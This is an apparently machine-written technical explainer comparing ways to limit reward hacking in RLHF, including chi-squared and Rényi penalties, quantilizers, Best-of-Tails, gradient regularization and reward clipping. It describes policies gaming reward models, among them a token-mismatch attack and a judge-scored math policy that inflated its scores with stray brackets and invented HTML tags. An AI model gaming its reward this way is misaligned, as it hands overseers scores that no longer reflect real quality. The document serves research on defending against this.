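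In the earlier three-response example, B's reward of 1 was all utility and C's reward of 5 was all error. With a threshold of 0, the χ² policy never produces A, produces B 99.5% of the time and C 0.5%, and has an average utility of 0.995. The KL-penalized policy with the same KL, 2.3 nats, produced C 29% of the time and had an average utility of 0.27. The χ² cap also fails if it is too loose. At a cap of 822, C's share again reaches 29%, and above 9,999 the policy with the highest average reward always produces C.

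Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, study a penalty that adds χ² to KL. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the optimal policy raises any response's probability by at most a factor of about 1 + R_max/β. Under KL alone, the factor can be as large as exp(R_max/β). With R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are 11 and about 22,000.

Their formula also shows how much higher than ordinary responses an exploit must score to take over. Under KL the required lead was β · ln(1/p), where p is the exploit's reference probability. With the added χ² term (halved, as they define it), the exploit reaches half of all responses when its lead is about

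β · (1/(2p) + ln(1/p)).

At β = 0.1, an exploit with a probability of 1 in 1,000 needs a lead of 51, compared with 0.69 under KL. One with a probability of one in a billion needs a lead of 50 million, compared with 2.07 under KL. Under the power law P(X > x) = 1/x², only one error in a billion exceeds about 31,600, which is far below the required 50 million. Rarity therefore gives a great deal of protection here, while it gave only limited protection under KL.

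### When a higher proxy reward guarantees higher utility

Cauchy–Schwarz bounds the error as well as the reward. If the error's root-mean-square size under the reference policy is s, its average size under another policy is at most s · √(1 + χ²). A reward model that is accurate on the reference policy's responses therefore stays fairly accurate for any policy with a small χ².

Huang and colleagues build on this to get a guarantee about true utility when training uses a fixed set of n human comparisons. Their method falls short of any chosen policy by at most an amount of order √((1 + χ²)/n), where χ² is the chosen policy's value. The method does well if some good policy has a small χ², even if the comparisons cover other policies poorly. The known guarantees for standard methods with a KL term depend on the policy that the data cover worst.

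χPO changes one line of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It replaces DPO's implicit reward, ln w, with w + ln w. The guarantee requires bounded rewards and a model able to represent the optimal policy. It also contains a factor of exp(2R_max), which is about 22,000 for rewards between 0 and 5, so it is more useful for showing how the shortfall shrinks with more data than for estimating the shortfall's size.

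Laidlaw and colleagues, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), start instead from the correlation r between proxy reward and true utility under the reference policy. With both scaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, one can write the proxy as r times the utility plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with utility. The remainder's average can rise by at most √χ². True utility must therefore have risen if the proxy reward has gained more than

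σ · √(1 − r²) · √χ².

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, sets the penalty strength to σ · √(1 − r²). At r = 0.8, the proxy reward has to rise by more than 0.6σ · √χ². Linear reweighting raises it by σ · √χ² as long as χ² is small enough that no weight would fall below zero, so it exceeds the required gain for any positive correlation. This argument doesn't require error and utility to be independent, unlike the guarantees that Kwa and colleagues gave for light-tailed errors.

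But σ and r describe the whole reference distribution, including responses that a developer has never sampled. The exploits with an error of 1,000,000 reduce r from nearly 1 to 0.03. A sample of a few thousand responses would almost certainly contain none of them, so the developer would set the penalty far too low.

Laidlaw and colleagues also change the penalty to compare how often the trained and reference policies reach each combination of situation and action. For an agent that acts over many steps, the usual penalty compares only the actions the two policies would take in the same situation. Suppose a robot takes one unusual step off a ledge and then behaves normally on the ground for 999 steps. The usual penalty counts only the unusual step, while the new one also counts the 999 steps on the ground, because the reference policy never goes there.

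To estimate this divergence, they train a second network to tell which of the two policies a situation came from. They tested the method in several environments known for reward hacking, and in all of them it led to higher true reward than penalties on actions did. The χ² version was less sensitive to the strength of the penalty than the KL version and often reached a higher true reward.

### What a Rényi limit guarantees

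Zhang and colleagues prove a bound for rewards whose tails shrink at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), up to constants. If C measures the reward's scale, the gain in average proxy reward is at most

C · (2^(1/θ) · (D_α + c)^(1/θ) + 2),

where c depends only on α and θ. This covers heavy tails with θ below 1, for which no such bound exists under KL. It does not cover power laws, which have heavier tails than exp(−x^θ) for every θ.

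The bound grows slowly as the divergence increases, but it isn't tight for small divergences. For θ = 0.5 and α = 2, the bound's conditions make c at least 9.1, so at zero divergence, where the true gain is zero, the formula still allows a gain of more than 300 times C. Cauchy–Schwarz gives a much better limit for small divergences, but that limit grows exponentially with D_2. This bound is better for large divergences because it grows roughly with the square of D_2. Both limit only the proxy reward, so neither implies that utility rises.

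The theorem also applies to a cap on the Rényi divergence, and a penalty on that divergence can still fail. If a policy draws only from responses with rewards above some level, and these have a total reference probability of p, every density ratio is 1/p or zero. D_α at every order then equals ln(1/p), the same as KL. If the reward's tail is exp(−√x), a level of 10,000 gives a divergence of 100, so with β = 1 the penalized objective exceeds 9,900. At a level of 1,000,000 it exceeds 999,000, and it keeps growing as the level rises.

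With a heavy-tailed reward, a Rényi penalty leaves the objective without a maximum, just as a KL penalty does. A χ² penalty works whenever the variance σ² is finite, because σ · √χ² − β · χ² is at most σ²/(4β).

### The Rényi experiments

Zhang and colleagues used a penalty with β = 1 in all their training runs. In the Qwen2.5-1.5B runs described earlier, the gold score collapsed under the KL penalty when they raised the proxy scores to the power 6, 8 or 10. When they repeated the test with Rényi penalties of orders from 2 to 10, the gold score typically rose and then leveled off, and higher proxy scores generally went with higher gold scores throughout.

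They repeated the test with heavy-tailed noise added to the rewards, and the gold score again leveled off. They say KL did worse here too, but they list only Rényi orders in the settings for this test, so it gives no direct comparison with KL.

In another experiment, the policy exploited a real weakness in a reward model instead of an artificial transformation. Language models represent text as token numbers, and different models use different numbers for the same text. Following the TOMPA attack, Zhang and colleagues passed the token numbers generated by the policy, Qwen3-1.7B, directly to a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B, without the prompt. The reward model received different text from what the policy had generated, and training could search for number sequences that the reward model happened to score highly. They trained on 5,000 prompts with eight responses each. To check quality,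 they converted the numbers to text using the Llama-based model's numbering and scored that text with an OpenAssistant reward model.

With KL, the training reward kept rising while the check score rose and then fell. The reward distribution also developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4 reduced this tail, order 4 more than order 2, and the check score leveled off instead of falling.

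These results are encouraging, but the Rényi runs may have avoided a collapse because their penalty was stronger, not because it had a different shape. D_α never decreases with α, so higher orders penalize the same policy more heavily when β = 1 for all of them. When an exploit rises from 1% to 10% of responses, the penalty is 0.14 under KL, 0.60 at order 2 and 2.05 at order 10. A fairer test would tune β separately for each divergence and compare the best gold scores. Zhang and colleagues instead compare the shapes of the curves, and a curve that levels off could still peak lower than one that later collapses.

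The gold score comes from another reward model, so it has its own errors. If both models overrate the same kind of response, both scores can rise while quality falls. It is also unclear why the penalty would have worked if training had come close to the optimum. Raised to the 8th power, a score of 3 becomes 6,561, which would outweigh a β = 1 penalty at any Rényi order, even for a response with a reference probability of 1 in 10^2,800. The stability in these runs probably comes from how training proceeds, including which responses it samples.

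### Capping the largest density ratio

The strictest approach limits the density ratio of every response. Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which does this, in a paper that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced in *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer ranks the reference policy's responses by proxy reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q. No response can become more than 1/q times as likely as under the reference policy. Of all policies that respect this cap, the quantilizer has the highest average proxy reward.

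The quantilizer's main guarantee concerns harm that the reward leaves out. MIRI gives the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market, with no penalty for causing a crash. If an action's harm is never negative and averages h under the reference policy, it averages at most h/q under the quantilizer. Suppose one response in a billion from the reference policy does 1,000 units of harm and the rest do none, for an average of 0.000001 units. At q = 0.01, the quantilizer's average is at most 0.0001 units. A policy that gave those harmful responses 1% of the time would average 10 units, yet its KL from the reference policy could be only 0.151 nats.

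A quantilizer can still fail to improve utility. It is the same rule as the threshold method that Kwa and colleagues analyzed, so if errors are heavy-tailed enough and independent of utility, its average utility returns to the reference level as q shrinks. If an exploit scores higher than everything else and has a reference probability of at least q, it can fill the entire top fraction, and the quantilizer gives no protection against it. Best-of-N also caps the density ratio, at N instead of 1/q.

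### Choosing the penalty for each prompt

Hsu and colleagues try to avoid choosing one penalty for all cases. Their method, Best-of-Tails, draws N responses from the reference policy and picks one at random, with weights that depend on the proxy reward and a parameter α. The weights come from the Tsallis divergence, a family that includes KL at α = 1 and χ² at α = 2. With rewards scaled to between 0 and 1, a reward U gets the weight

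[1 + (α − 1) · U/λ]^(1/(α−1)),

where λ has the same role as β. As α approaches 1, this becomes the exponential weight exp(U/λ), and at α = 2 it is linear. At λ = 0.1, a response with the top score is about 22,000 times as likely to be picked as one with a score of 0 under exponential weights, but only 11 times as likely under linear ones.

The method sets α for each prompt using a Hill estimate of how the scores approach their maximum. When many responses score near the maximum, which Hsu and colleagues call a heavy tail, α moves toward 2. When few do, α moves toward 1, so the method selects more aggressively to find them.

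Best-of-Tails was tested with three language models and four reward models on grade-school mathematics, competition mathematics and multiple-choice questions. As N rose to 1,024, best-of-N and exponential weights typically improved accuracy at first and then reduced it. Linear weights avoided the decline but stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached higher accuracy than linear weights and lost less accuracy as N grew than best-of-N and exponential weights. Results were similar on general instructions, with another reward model as the judge.

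These results don't show that the method protects against rare, enormous errors. Suppose the scale must cover exploits with a reward of 10,000, while ordinary scores stay below 5. After scaling, almost every response would be far from the maximum. The Hill estimate would then usually be small, and the method would tend toward exponential weights, which favor exploits most strongly. Its tail estimate is useful for deciding how hard to search among bounded scores, which is a different problem from the one Kwa and colleagues describe.

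### Avoiding sharp maxima

Gradient regularization penalizes the squared size of the gradient, which measures how steeply the average reward changes with the model's parameters, instead of penalizing distance from the reference policy. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, justify this penalty by arguing that exploits are often sharp maxima of the proxy reward, where a small change in the response causes a large change in score. If true utility changes more gradually, such sharp changes must be errors. To estimate the penalty's effect, they compute the gradient, move the parameters slightly along it, and compute it again.

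They searched for the best strength of each penalty, so this comparison with KL is fairer than one with a single fixed β. The table shows some of their results for Qwen2.5 models.

| Task and model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Win rate on general instructions, 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics with a rule-based reward, 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
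| Mathematics with a language model as judge, 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics with a language model as judge, 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The last two rows are the clearest cases of reward hacking. A small language model scored each answer from 1 to 5. Without a penalty, the policy learned to inflate its scores with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, even though the scoring model had been given the correct answer. Accuracy for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9%. The gradient also grew when this kind of hacking began, so a developer might be able to use that growth as a warning sign.

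Ackermann and colleagues also found that periodically replacing the reference policy with the current one worked better than a fixed reference in most of their summarization tests. With Pythia 1B, the win rate rose from 62.2% to 78.1%. In theory, several rounds of replacement have the same optimum as one round with a smaller β, but reducing β didn't produce the same improvement, so the training path evidently matters as well as the optimum. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gain to flatter maxima.

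Their theoretical argument assumes that responses vary continuously, but text is discrete. They also warn that the penalty could favor a flat maximum where the reward is wrong. A policy that always produces one exploit is an extreme case, because its reward never varies and the gradient is therefore zero. None of their experiments used a heavy-tailed reward, so it is unclear whether the method would prevent catastrophic Goodhart.

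### Clipping the reward

Developers can also keep the same KL limit and clip the proxy reward at a maximum. This removes the upper tail, but the benefit depends heavily on the maximum chosen. The table again uses standard normal utility, exploits with an error of 10,000 and a total probability of one in a billion, and a KL cap of 5 nats.

| Maximum reward | Gain in true utility |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.002 |
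| 100 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 2.4 |

Capping scores at 5 recovers almost all of the possible gain, because exploits then score only slightly higher than the best ordinary responses and are much rarer. With a cap of 100, exploits still score far higher than those responses. With a cap of 2, excellent responses score no higher than good ones, so optimization doesn't favor them. A developer can choose a sensible cap from a sample of ordinary scores without knowing anything about the exploits.

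Clipping works when true utility has a natural range. In the earlier trading example, it hid rare, enormous losses. It can also hide rare, enormous gains, so that the policy learns to avoid a strategy that depends on them. Whatever maximum is chosen, clipping can't distinguish a real gain of 1,000 from a recording error of the same size.

### The cost to rare good responses

Limits on the density ratio have the same difficulty, because they depend only on probabilities and rewards. If C's reward of 5 in the three-response example were all utility, as B's is, the KL-penalized policy would have an average utility of 1.72, and the χ² policy with the same KL would have 1.02. Linear weights were the better choice in the original example only because C was an exploit.

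The drawback of a χ² limit is greatest when training is meant to produce new abilities. If a correct solution has a probability of one in a billion under the reference policy, making it nearly certain requires a χ² of about a billion, but a KL of only 20.7 nats. A χ² limit strict enough to stop rare exploits would therefore also stop the model from learning to produce this solution reliably. Developers could raise the solution's probability in stages by replacing the reference policy after each one, but an exploit's probability could rise in the same way.

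Reducing this drawback requires some evidence about which high scores are wrong. When training image generators, He et al. get this evidence by comparing an image's rank in its batch under the proxy reward with its average rank under two other reward models. They apply the KL penalty only to the images that the proxy ranks much higher than the other models do. In their tests, penalizing about 10% of images was enough to prevent reward hacking. This leaves the policy free to favor unusual images that all the models rate highly. The method fails if the other models make the same mistake as the proxy, and the selected images still face only a KL penalty, which an extremely large error can outweigh.
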